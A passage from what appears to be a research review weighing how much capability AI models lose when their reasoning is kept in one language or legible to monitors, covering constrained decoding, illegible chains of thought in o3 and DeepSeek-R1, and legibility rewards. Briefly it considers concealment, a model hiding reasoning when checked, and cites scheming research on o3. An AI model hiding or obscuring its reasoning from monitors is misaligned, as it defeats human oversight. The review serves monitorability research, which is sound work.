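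The original model did well on Spanish versions of AIME problems because it ignored the language of the question and reasoned in English. Its accuracy fell after training made it reason in Spanish. Chen and colleagues suspect the model had learned standard phrases such as "let x be" mostly in English, and that the Spanish equivalents trigger the right method less reliably. They also report drops of 10 to 24 points on medical questions, which they attribute to reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Averaging the weights of the original model with those of three fine-tuned versions recovered much of the medical accuracy in Japanese and French without further training.

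### Reasoning in two languages at once

Requiring a single language rules out mixing languages, which may work best for some questions. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (Son, Yang et al., 2025) reports that models reasoning in English about Korean questions often mistranslate them, then wander off topic as they lose track of the original wording. The researchers therefore had Qwen3-32B write solutions mostly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They kept only solutions with 5% to 20% Korean characters, then fine-tuned two models on reasoning in English, in Korean, or in this mixture.

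| Model and reasoning language | Korean language and culture | Mathematics | Professional and academic exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, English | 50.3% | 48.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean | 40.6% | 25.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, mixed | 54.9% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, English | 66.2% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean | 67.2% | 31.8% | 53.4% |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, mixed | 74.6% | 57.4% | 64.4% |

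The baselines are fairer here than in the other studies because the three versions of each model differ only in the language of the reasoning they were trained on, so extra training doesn't explain the gains. The mixture came first in five of the six comparisons, but its lead over English in mathematics is uncertain. The published percentages fit a test of 129 questions, which each model answered once. If so, the mixture beat English by ten questions on Gemma and lost by four on Kanana, and either difference could be due to chance.

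Reasoning in Korean scored 22 to 29 points lower than reasoning in English on the same mathematics test, a gap far too large to be noise. Part of this gap may have arisen because the Korean versions learned from worse examples. The teacher model, Qwen3-32B, probably reasons less well in Korean than in English, and Son and colleagues didn't check whether its answers were correct before training on them.

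### A gap in skill, not the price of readability

Most of the capability loss in these experiments reflects how much better the models reason in English than in other languages. The Ukrainian run in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* shows this most directly. Before training, Llama solved 80.2% of GSM8K problems in English and 53.8% of them in Ukrainian. Training on Ukrainian problems without a constraint raised the Ukrainian score by 17.1 points and the English score by only 0.6. Llama had mainly learned to apply the arithmetic it could already do in English to Ukrainian questions.

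The same happened to a larger model, OLMo-2-7B, when the researchers trained it on Chinese problems. Before training, it solved 35.8% of the test problems only when they were posed in English. After training, when it reasoned almost entirely in English, that share fell to 9.9%. It also solved the English versions of 95.7% of the problems it now solved in Chinese.

If skill in a language is what matters, a model that reasons well in one language should rarely switch to another. Llama-3.1-8B, a multilingual model of similar size to OLMo-2-7B, reached 91.3% on the Chinese problems with no language constraint and still wrote 91% of its words in Chinese. Requiring it to reason in Chinese would have lowered its accuracy by almost nothing. The gains from extra training in M-Thinker also suggest that skill matters, since practice in a language improves a model's skill in it without changing how readable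 the language is.

As Llama's accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose, the English share of its words went from 16% to 97%. A developer who wanted English reasoning so that a monitor could read it would have gotten it without losing any accuracy. The 5 to 10 points lost by staying in Ukrainian are therefore a poor estimate of what a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable for safety purposes. DeepSeek's and Mistral's language rewards are closer to that case, because they mostly kept reasoning in languages the models already handled well.

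A strict English-only rule might still slightly reduce performance on questions that depend on local terms, as Kanana's 8-point lead for mixed reasoning on Korean culture suggests. But an English reader could follow most of a text in which only names and quotations are Korean. The collapse experiments can't show whether English itself would stay readable under longer training. They counted English words without testing whether the sentences made sense, and small models trained on arithmetic may not have trained long enough to develop the odd vocabulary seen in o3, or needed it for the task.

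The loss of capability matters to users who read only Ukrainian and to anyone who has to audit a system in that language. An alternative is to let the model reason in English and translate the result. *Think Natively* describes translating English answers as standard industry practice but leaves it out of its comparison because it requires extra models and computation. A translation of English reasoning is easier to trust than a translation of unreadable reasoning, since a bilingual person or a second model can check it against the original. However, this approach would not fully close the gap between languages. Even when Llama reasoned in English, it scored 9.9 points lower on the Ukrainian problems than on the English versions, probably because it misread some questions or the translated problems contained errors.

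## Forcing a finished model to stay in one language

Keeping a finished model in one language as it writes takes less compute than retraining it. Some of the best-known figures on language mixing come from experiments of this kind, but the results differ even in the direction of the effect. Barring English lowered one model's accuracy on Chinese mathematics problems, while confining other models to Latin or Han (Chinese) script raised theirs.

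### Removing tokens before the model chooses

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score at each step, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Constrained decoding adds a step before the draw. A program finds the tokens that belong to a banned language or script and sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. The remaining probabilities then grow in proportion until they add up to 1. If $p(t)$ is a token's original probability and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

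$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In one solution by Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero ends with the English word "undefined". Suppose the model gave that word a probability of 60%, gave two Chinese alternatives 25% and 10%, and left 5% for other Chinese words. If English is barred, the Chinese probabilities rise to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, and the model continues from whichever Chinese word it draws. Li and colleagues point out that one of the two alternatives can also mean "meaningless" and the other can imply "not yet defined". Each takes two tokens, while "undefined" takes one.

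The mask works one token at a time, so it can't steer the model away from a sentence that will need an English word later. QwQ also wrote, in Chinese, that it remembered a method called "polynomial long division", with the name in English. A mask would block the name only after the model had written the words leading up to it. A model trained to write only Chinese could have learned the Chinese name or phrased the sentence differently.

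Formulas need an exemption here too, so Li and colleagues lifted the ban inside brackets, although English words could in principle slip through there. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) describes a less restrictive filter. A small network uses the model's internal state to predict which groups of tokens are appropriate next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or everything else. The filter blocks the other groups only when the model might otherwise have sampled one of their tokens. It could therefore allow an English technical term in a Chinese sentence and still block an accidental language switch. But like other methods based on script, it can't keep a model in French instead of English.

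### What QwQ lost without English

Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview the MATH500 problems in Chinese. It solved 90.6% of them when it was free to switch languages, and its accuracy was 5.6 points lower when it was barred from using English. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0017, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% interval for the drop of roughly 2 to 9 points. They ran the comparison on three benchmarks in two languages, but correcting for six tests would raise the p-value to only about 0.01.

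The p-value also gives a rough estimate of how many answers changed. A net loss of 28 problems would be that significant if the restricted model failed about 54 problems that the free model solved, and solved about 26 of the 47 that the free model got wrong. Many of these changes are probably luck, because a single changed word early in a long solution can alter everything after it. The test allows for such luck, and the net loss still looks real.

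The loss is large for the amount of text involved. QwQ wrote only 4.28% of its tokens outside Chinese, so removing them lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points per percentage point of tokens. On the same benchmark, the average loss in the Ukrainian experiment was 0.14. The few English words may be unusually useful, since they include technical terms and phrases such as "wait a minute" that introduce a check. Or the mask itself may lower accuracy, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Blocking a similar number of Chinese words at random would help separate the two explanations, but they report no such control.

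An English-only rule barely affects accuracy on English questions. QwQ mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts but in only 0.6% of its answers to English ones (3 of 500). Li and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable token, so blocking Chinese couldn't change a solution that contained none. The rule could therefore change at most 3 answers and lower accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

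Many newer models reason in English even when the question is in another language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that on INCLUDE, a multilingual test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did 91–99% of its reasoning in English while answering in the language of the question. Alibaba's Qwen3 models behaved similarly, although some reasoned partly in Chinese and Russian on another test. An English-only rule would seldom affect such models.

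More reinforcement learning could change this. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with GRPO, on English problems. The share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed answers scored higher than unmixed ones, for example 0.68 against 0.44, so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200 the unmixed answers scored higher, but judging by the percentages, there were only 64 answers per checkpoint, and 9 of them were unmixed at this one. Mixing may not have caused the higher scores, but the rise in mixing shows that QwQ's 0.6% can't be assumed to hold for other models on English prompts.

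### Choosing when to switch

A ban removes both useful and harmful language switches. To tell them apart, Li and colleagues intervened at one position at a time, either blocking a switch that QwQ was about to make or forcing one where it would have stayed in the same language. They let the model finish both versions and compared the answers. On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination, they labelled 2,670 such positions. The switch made no difference to the answer in 76% of them. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14% and did the reverse in 10%.

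They used these labels to train a probe, a small network that takes QwQ's activations as input and predicts whether a switch would help. During decoding, the probe blocked switches it predicted would hurt and forced ones it predicted would help. Accuracy rose by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze and by 1.62 on MATH500. The abstract gives the 2.92 figure directly after the 5.6-point loss on MATH500, so it is easy to mistake it for a MATH500 result.

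The evidence for the probe is thin. Each test used a fifth of the problems, or about 24 from Gaokao Cloze, so a gain of 2.92 points there is less than one extra correct answer per test. The gains had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across five random splits. A probe trained on Gaokao Cloze also did better on MATH500 (a gain of 3.0 points) than one trained on MATH500 itself, which suggests the exact figures are mostly noise.

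Barring English also raised QwQ's accuracy on Gaokao Cloze. Li and colleagues attribute this to the problems probably appearing mostly in Chinese in the training data. Without constraints, the model scored 87.7% on the Chinese versions and 84.3% on the English ones, yet it still tended to drift into English. But two thirds of the probe's interventions on the same benchmark pushed the model towards English. Both results could be right if QwQ often switches at the wrong moments. The gain from barring English could also be chance. If answers change at the rate seen on MATH500, a test with 118 problems can reliably detect only a gap of at least about 10 points.

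### Which language the rule imposes

In theory, constrained decoding can either raise or lower accuracy. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes two extreme cases. Accuracy falls to zero if a constraint excludes every chain of thought that leads to the right answer, and it is perfect if the constraint permits only those chains. A language rule falls somewhere in between, and it helps when the reasoning it permits is correct more often than the model's unconstrained reasoning.

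Wang and colleagues, whose entropy measure of language mixing appeared earlier, used constrained decoding to restrict three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 to a single script. Accuracy rose substantially when the models worked through Arabic, Hindi or Japanese problems in Latin or Han script. Neither script is limited to one language, since French also uses Latin script and Japanese uses many Han characters, but models like these would probably reason in English or Chinese.

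The two experiments used the same operation, but Li and colleagues took away English, which QwQ uses for many technical terms, while Wang and colleagues took away scripts in which the distilled models reason relatively poorly and left the ones they handle best. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how well the model solves that kind of problem in the imposed language, compared with the language it would otherwise have used. Wang and colleagues also found that the mix of scripts in the written reasoning closely matches the mix in the models' internal representations. This fits the idea that models drift towards the languages they process best, though the match doesn't establish the cause.

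Without an intervention, it is hard to tell whether mixing languages helps. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analyzed more than 80,000 chains of thought. Correct answers were associated with reasoning mostly in English, accurate switches and a more even mix of languages, while frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. But QwQ tends to write longer solutions for harder problems, and it switches somewhat more often per token in longer solutions. Frequent switching may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling, and stopping it might not help.

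### Asking a model or starting its reasoning

Many experiments use a weaker method than a mask. They either ask the model to reason in a given language or write the first sentence of its reasoning in that language and let the model continue. In 2025, Qi and colleagues reported that on XReasoning, their multilingual benchmark, prompts and small-scale training made models reason in the user's language more often but lowered their accuracy.

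Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar trade-off in eight models. They either asked the model to reason in the language of the question or started its reasoning with a sentence in that language, such as "By Request, I will begin to think in German". The table shows results on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The middle two columns are averages over 14 languages other than English. In each cell, the first figure is the result when the model was asked, and the second is the result when its reasoning was started for it.

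| Model | Reasoning in the question's language | Accuracy, 14 languages | Accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34% → 77% | 28.0% → 20.2% | 47% → 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67% → 86% | 37.4% → 34.4% | 58% → 58% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39% → 89% | 45.4% → 38.9% | 69% → 69% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26% → 91% | 59.4% → 54.0% | 76% → 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% → 91% | 68.1% → 57.2% | 77% → 71% |
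| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36% → 91% | 63.3% → 62.5% | 78% → 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% → 71% | 60.6% → 62.2% | 81% → 80% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 19% → 86% | 67.5% → 70.2% | 84% → 86% |

The English column is a placebo test, because the models reason in English on English questions under either method. Any change in accuracy there comes from the method. Across the eight models, starting the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points in the other languages and 1.8 points in English. Nearly half of the average loss may therefore be unrelated to the language of the reasoning. The three models that lost accuracy most clearly in English, by 4 to 7 points, are also among the four that lost the most in other languages.

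The three largest models' scores barely fell or improved. Some of the improvement may come from a poor baseline. When asked to use a language but not forced to, Qwen3-32B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3-14B, so something other than ability probably lowered its score. It also kept to the requested language less than the others did.

The loss varied far more by language. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy fell by 1.4 points in French, 8.9 in Swahili and 9.9 in Yoruba. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 4% in Swahili, although guessing among four options would score 25%. A score that far below chance means the model usually failed to give a usable answer, which is a more basic failure than reasoning less well.

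Forced scores can also be too high, because a model that slips back into English gets the benefit of reasoning in English. *ExpLang* (2026) proposes two corrections. One scores only the answers whose reasoning stayed in the required language, and the other counts every lapse as an error. On one test, Qwen3-4B stayed in the required language 73.3% of the time and scored 73.8% on the first measure and 54.2% on the second. Neither measures capability cleanly, because the first may leave out the questions that were hardest to reason about in the required language, and the second marks correct answers wrong if the reasoning switched languages.

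### Forcing compared with training

In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) report results on recent models that help test whether forcing a model to reason in a language lowers capability more than training it to do so. They forced Qwen3.5-4B to reason in a given language by starting its reasoning with a translation of "Here's a thinking process to solve the problem:". They also trained two versions of Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on the same data, one with reasoning in English and the other with reasoning in many languages. The table shows average scores in languages other than English on five of their six benchmarks.

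| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B, free | Qwen3.5-4B, forced | Tiny Aya, trained on English reasoning | Tiny Aya, trained to use the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyMath (mathematics) | 39.8 | 27.6 | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| MIST-OEG (open-ended writing) | 79.9 | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Marco-Bench-MIF (following instructions) | 23.8 | 33.8 | 52.8 | 50.7 |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 78.6 | 77.0 | 72.3 | 70.7 |
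| Macaron-MCQ (cultural knowledge) | 37.0 | 37.7 | 42.6 | 39.8 |

Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that forcing is no substitute for training. The trained model kept to the user's language in more than 93% of its chains of thought on every benchmark and lost at most 2 or 3 points on all of them except PolyMath. Forcing lowered Qwen's scores on PolyMath and MIST-OEG by about 12 points each.

The loss on MIST-OEG, however, is weak evidence about the effect of language. On that benchmark's English prompts, where Qwen reasoned in English anyway, the same opening phrase lowered its score from 90.8 to 57.3. A phrase about solving a problem may be a bad way to start creative writing. On PolyMath, the phrase barely changed the English score (24.6 to 23.7), so the PolyMath loss probably comes from the change of language. It is odd, though, that Qwen's English score was so far below its average in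 other languages.

On PolyMath, it also isn't clear that training hurts performance less than forcing does. The trained model lost 7.5 points, but that was 40% of the English-trained version's score, while the forced model lost 31% of its unforced score. Across all five benchmarks in the table, the average losses were similar, at 3.1 points for forcing and 2.7 for training, partly because forcing raised one of Qwen's scores by 10 points. The comparison also involves two different base models. Forcing the English-trained Tiny Aya to use the user's language would have been a more direct test, but the main results don't include it.

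The forced model's reasoning often fell into loops, which is the clearest sign that forcing exaggerates the cost. On the instruction-following benchmark, more than 60% of its four-token sequences repeated earlier ones. A model stuck in a loop can use up its token limit before it reaches an answer. The trained Tiny Aya repeated itself much less and averaged under 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Looping results from putting a model in an unfamiliar situation, and training can reduce it without relaxing the language rule.

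Training under the rule can fail if the model rarely reasons in the required language. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) used GRPO with a language reward to train a version of Qwen3-8B that had received extra pretraining on Japanese text, and it learned to reason in Japanese within a few hundred steps. When Jinnai applied the same reward to the original Qwen3-8B, only 6 of 192 chains of thought contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. The reward had almost no Japanese reasoning to reinforce. Forcing would probably have made that model write Japanese, but the resulting capability loss would mostly have reflected how little Japanese reasoning it had learned.

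Jinnai's trained model was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks but fell behind on Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. Jinnai suspects the training mixture caused this, because most of the tasks were in English even though the reasoning was in Japanese. The English results may overstate the model's relative performance, because all the models were limited to 4,096 tokens and Jinnai had trained this one to stay within that limit. On one biology question it reasoned in 1,646 characters, while Qwen3-8B used 11,963, so the limit may have cut off some of Qwen3-8B's answers to harder questions.

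These results suggest that QwQ would probably have lost less than 5.6 points if it had been trained to reason only in Chinese. Li and colleagues found that a later release, QwQ-32B, switched language in only 29.2% of its answers to Chinese prompts, and they suspect that Alibaba had added a language constraint. A mask would have less to remove from that model's reasoning, but the preview is the only model on which they tested barring English.

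## Unreadable text in reasoning and whether it helps

A chain of thought can stay in one language and still be impossible to follow, like o3's "glean disclaim disclaim". o3 also overuses certain words. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" is about 8,300 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in normal text. DeepSeek-R1 has produced something closer to random words. nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* quotes a passage about a chemistry question that begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

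Other strange text is a private shorthand that a reader could decode with some effort. While playing an unfamiliar puzzle game, GPT-6 Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" in its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this is a plan for changing, in order, two colored mechanisms.

### Why reasoning becomes unreadable

Whether a readability rule reduces a model's capability depends on why the strange text appears. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, which may operate together, and suggests how to tell them apart. The last row of the table adds a seventh, a fault in the software that runs the model.

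| Explanation | What happens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | Odd words express useful ideas more efficiently | Removing them hurts accuracy a lot |
| Accidental habit | Training reinforces words that happened to appear in successful answers | Removing them hurts little or not at all |
| Fresh start | Filler pushes a failed line of thought further back | Removing it hurts somewhat |
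| Drift | Wording wanders because nothing holds it in place | Penalizing odd language costs nothing |
| Concealment | The model hides its reasoning from readers | Odd text increases when people are likely to be checking |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned patterns interfere with each other | Odd text increases on unusual questions |
| Serving fault | The host's software distorts the output | Odd text varies between hosts, and accuracy is higher without it |

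A model can pick up accidental habits because GRPO reinforces every token in a successful answer, including a word the model happened to repeat after a good step. Meta seems to have seen this when it trained its Code World Model. According to a passage from Meta's paper quoted in the discussion of 1a3orn's post, gibberish usually lowered rewards and declined at first, but could increase later when some answers containing it succeeded.

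The evidence for concealment is weak. In o3's reasoning, "marinade" was slightly less common on alignment tests, where a model might expect people to be checking, than on science puzzles. 1a3orn also doubts that drift is the whole explanation, because keeping reasoning in human language seems to lower performance somewhat. But this is weak evidence against drift if it rests on DeepSeek's ablation, which was a single pair of runs on a small model.

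o3's repeated words may not come from its capability training at all. In the comments on 1a3orn's later essay *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a co-author of the original research on o3's scheming writes that the repetition seems almost entirely due to safety training that OpenAI applied afterwards. Before that stage, o3 already gave words new meanings, but it did not repeat them in long strings. The best-known examples of unreadable reasoning may therefore reveal little about what reinforcement learning for correct answers does to a model's language.

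### Jose's tests of 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tried to measure whether models use the unreadable text they produce. He gave 14 models graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and removed the answer choices to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Claude. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

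GPT-4o graded the chains of thought in chunks of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less legible text. Text that scored 3 was somewhat condensed, and text that scored above 5 was difficult to monitor. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible chains of thought, though the final answers were always legible. Legibility got worse towards the end of a trace, and it was worse on harder questions even after Jose adjusted for length. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

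To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut QwQ's chains of thought at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately from the text before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53%. This must be a relative fall, because Jose also reports a 36% increase in wrong answers, and a fall of 53 percentage points would have more than doubled them. The two figures agree if accuracy fell from about 40% to about 19%, a loss of 21 points.

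In a second test, Jose sampled 100 QwQ answers to each question and compared their legibility with their correctness. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, with an average of 0.061, which Jose treats as practically zero. He concluded that QwQ makes some use of illegible text but does not reason better with it than with plain language, so training a model to write legibly should not reduce its capability much.

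### Why cutting a trace cannot price illegibility

The cut removed much more than the illegible text. Suppose a chain of thought has four chunks and only the third is illegible. The model has to answer from the first two, although the fourth may contain a legible calculation that leads to the answer. It also loses the computation it would have done while writing the last two chunks. Cutting a legible trace in half would lower accuracy too, and Jose's result doesn't include that comparison.

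Deleting only the gibberish would not fully solve the problem. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a report from the SPAR research mentorship program, points out that an edited trace is unlike anything the model would write. This difference alone could lower accuracy, even if the deleted text contained no information. The report suggests training one copy of the starting model on the original traces and another on the same traces without the gibberish, then comparing the two.

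Jose's first test compares a model that finishes its reasoning with one that has to stop early. Even a large loss in that test wouldn't show that a legibility constraint reduces capability, because the model might have done just as well if it had written the part that was cut off in plain English.

The correlation test is closer to the right comparison, since both kinds of trace are complete and answer the same question. But a correlation of 0.061 could still matter. If half of the traces were legible and the model was right half the time, it would mean an accuracy gap of about 6 percentage points between legible and illegible traces, which is larger than many of the accuracy losses measured for language constraints. A model may also start producing gibberish when an attempt is already going badly, which would hide any benefit from the gibberish.

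Jose took the Claude models as further evidence that legible reasoning sacrifices little capability, because they performed very well and remained readable. However, according to the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, Anthropic has since acknowledged rewarding the chain of thought directly in earlier models, and it trained later models on those models' traces. The Claude models show that a readable model can be highly capable, but measuring how much this training reduced capability would require a version trained without it.

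### The same model on another host

Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. nostalgebraist suspected that one of these hosts had configured R1 badly, because the examples looked like tokens drawn almost at random from the model's vocabulary. nostalgebraist had seen similar text from faulty hosts before, in final answers as well as in reasoning. Jose's requests had gone to Targon, so nostalgebraist repeated the experiment on another host, Novita, using Jose's code, the same 100 questions and three samples per question. Both hosts appear to have stored the model's weights in the same compressed 8-bit format.

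| R1 on GPQA Diamond without answer choices | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of R1's traces scored above 7, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that percentage from the published data and found about 20%. With roughly 300 answers per host, the 3.9-point rise in right answers is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The 11.5-point fall in wrong answers is about three standard errors and is probably real.

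The difference was largest where Targon's text was least legible. On questions with an average illegibility of at least 7, Targon's copy got 78% wrong and Novita's got 48% wrong. These questions were harder, since Novita's copy got only 29% wrong overall. The pattern fits a fault that garbles long traces, because hard questions produce long traces.

Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He wrote that he should have compared the hosts' accuracy before choosing one. He also passed on feedback that the grader had given poor scores to some legible but hard-to-follow text. Jose still thinks the tests on QwQ are informative, and he suspects that the Qwen models are less sensitive to the host, though he is not confident. nostalgebraist re-ran only R1, so it is unknown whether a similar fault affected QwQ and therefore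 the 53% result.

Jose disputed one inference from the re-run, arguing that gibberish could help a model more than writing nothing and still be worse than clear reasoning. nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the gibberish did not help R1 do better than it could have done with legible reasoning. The re-run supports that narrower point, but it does not measure how much capability a model loses under a legibility constraint, because both hosts ran a model with the same training. It mainly shows that experimenters using a faulty host can mistake damaged output for a product of reinforcement learning.

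### Producing nonsense on purpose

The SPAR researchers used GRPO to train two Qwen models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, mostly at grade-school level. They tried to make the reasoning unreadable by varying the sampling temperature, the penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and the number of tokens allowed. Grok 4 Fast rated readability from 0 to 100.

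High temperature had the strongest effect. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for less predictable text, accuracy rose or held steady on grade-school problems while the model wrote more and more nonsense. One solution had foreign characters and scraps of code in the middle of sentences but still included the correct calculation, "$560 / $80 = 7 weeks". The model wrote little or no nonsense at a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus. On a larger and harder set of problems, it learned to write nonsense at 1.5 even without the bonus, and it still wrote some when the researchers lowered the temperature to 1.

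A high temperature produces stray tokens because it raises the chance of unlikely words. If a token's probability is $p(t)$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ it is

$$p_T(t) = \frac{p(t)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives 99.9% to one token and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 100,000 others, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 raises the others' combined share to about 32%. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, but a model trained at this temperature still has to solve problems in text full of random tokens. The SPAR models apparently learned to ignore them. Their reasoning stayed legible between the stray tokens, so a readability rule that removed only the nonsense would probably not have reduced their performance.

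The researchers also reversed the usual penalty, so that a model was rewarded for moving away from the reference copy. The models often solved the problem normally and then added long strings of repeated symbols, an easy way to differ from the reference without spoiling the answer. At a temperature of 0.3, models with the same reversed penalty often stayed fully legible.

Length budgets were the most direct test of useful compression, because they reward a model for fitting more reasoning into fewer tokens. After a short training run, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 270 tokens on problems with a 10-token budget and scored 86.5%, against 88.8% on problems with a 500-token budget. In a longer experiment, the researchers gradually lowered the budgets during training. By the end, the model used about 180 tokens per answer, and its accuracy had fallen to 47% from a peak of 80%. Another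 run aimed for exactly 50 tokens, and by the end the model mostly filled them without doing any useful calculation. None of these runs produced a compact code that worked, though a larger model might find one.

Forcing a model to write more than it needs may be another source of nonsense. One commenter on the SPAR report had trained a small Qwen model to forecast events and saw its reasoning get shorter. A penalty for straying from about 1,000 tokens stopped the shortening, but the reasoning turned into what the commenter called "gobbledygook". The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote. Another commenter expects that a model trained for long enough would start to use whatever gibberish it writes, because it is there. The SPAR runs were too short to rule this out.

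### Whether shorthand saves anything

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with a length penalty, which gave it an incentive to develop an efficient shorthand. In *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, 1a3orn gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, V3.2 dropped verbs and spaces and abbreviated the names. But "Dg" and "Fs" each take two tokens, one more than "Dog" and "Fish". Restoring the full names in one passage reduced it from 92 tokens to 89.

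1a3orn concludes that V3.2 was imitating the way people write quick notes. One of the occasional Chinese phrases in its reasoning supports this, because it contains a wrong character with the same pronunciation as the right one, a mistake that a person typing Chinese phonetically could easily make. If this kind of shorthand saves no tokens, asking for full words would not lengthen the reasoning. Dropping verbs should save some tokens, though, and 1a3orn didn't count the tokens saved over a whole solution.

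GPT-6 Astra's notation is a better candidate for useful compression. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so players must work out the rules. In the standard test, Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves, and ARC Prize found these more precise and dense than other models' notes. They recorded positions, rules and plans in a form close to computer code. But ARC Prize did not test Astra with notes in full sentences, so the value of the shorthand is unknown. Much of it is also easy to decode. A person who knew the game could follow "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but a program that measures legibility by counting English words could score it as unreadable.

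Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test at its highest effort setting. It scored 98.6% at the same effort setting in a different setup, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The gap suggests that Astra's visible notes left out a lot of useful information. It doesn't measure how much making those notes readable lowers performance, since the second setup gave the model much more to work with.

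### Traces that teach well but read badly

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether readable reasoning makes worse training material. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on questions about overlapping events, using R1's original traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and short traces that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts.

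R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models (all but Qwen3-8B), and the program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. People's ratings put them in almost the reverse order. For each type of trace, 25 participants rated five examples on a scale of 1 to 5. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 on questions such as whether the reader could follow each step, while the other types scored between 4.2 and 4.9. Participants also found R1's traces the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the program's traces.

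Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should optimize traces only for performance and produce separate explanations for users. But the traces they compared differ in length and content as well as readability. The summaries had to be under 100 words, and R1's traces were often much longer. A model trained on R1's traces learns to write more before it answers, which gives it more computation. The low ratings of R1's traces may also reflect their length, since they were verbose rather than full of gibberish. A fairer test would use versions of R1's traces rewritten for clarity, without shortening them or removing any steps.

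### Rewarding reasoning that other models can follow

Experiments published in 2026 come closer to measuring the capability cost, because they train a model to be easier to follow and compare it with one trained only for correct answers. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) have three "listener" models continue a reasoning trace from its first 25%, 50% or 75%. The model being trained gets a higher reward the more often the listeners reach its answer, right or wrong.

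The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus in several ways. Their full method first trains the model with the listener reward, then fine-tunes it on correct answers but not on the reasoning text. The table shows averages over four reasoning tests. GPT-OSS-20B judged legibility using the rubric from Emmons and colleagues.

| Training | Qwen accuracy | Phi accuracy | Qwen legibility |
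|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 54.6% | 91.1 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 49.3% | 94.7 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 50.6% | 93.2 |
| Full method | 53.0% | 53.0% | 94.1 |

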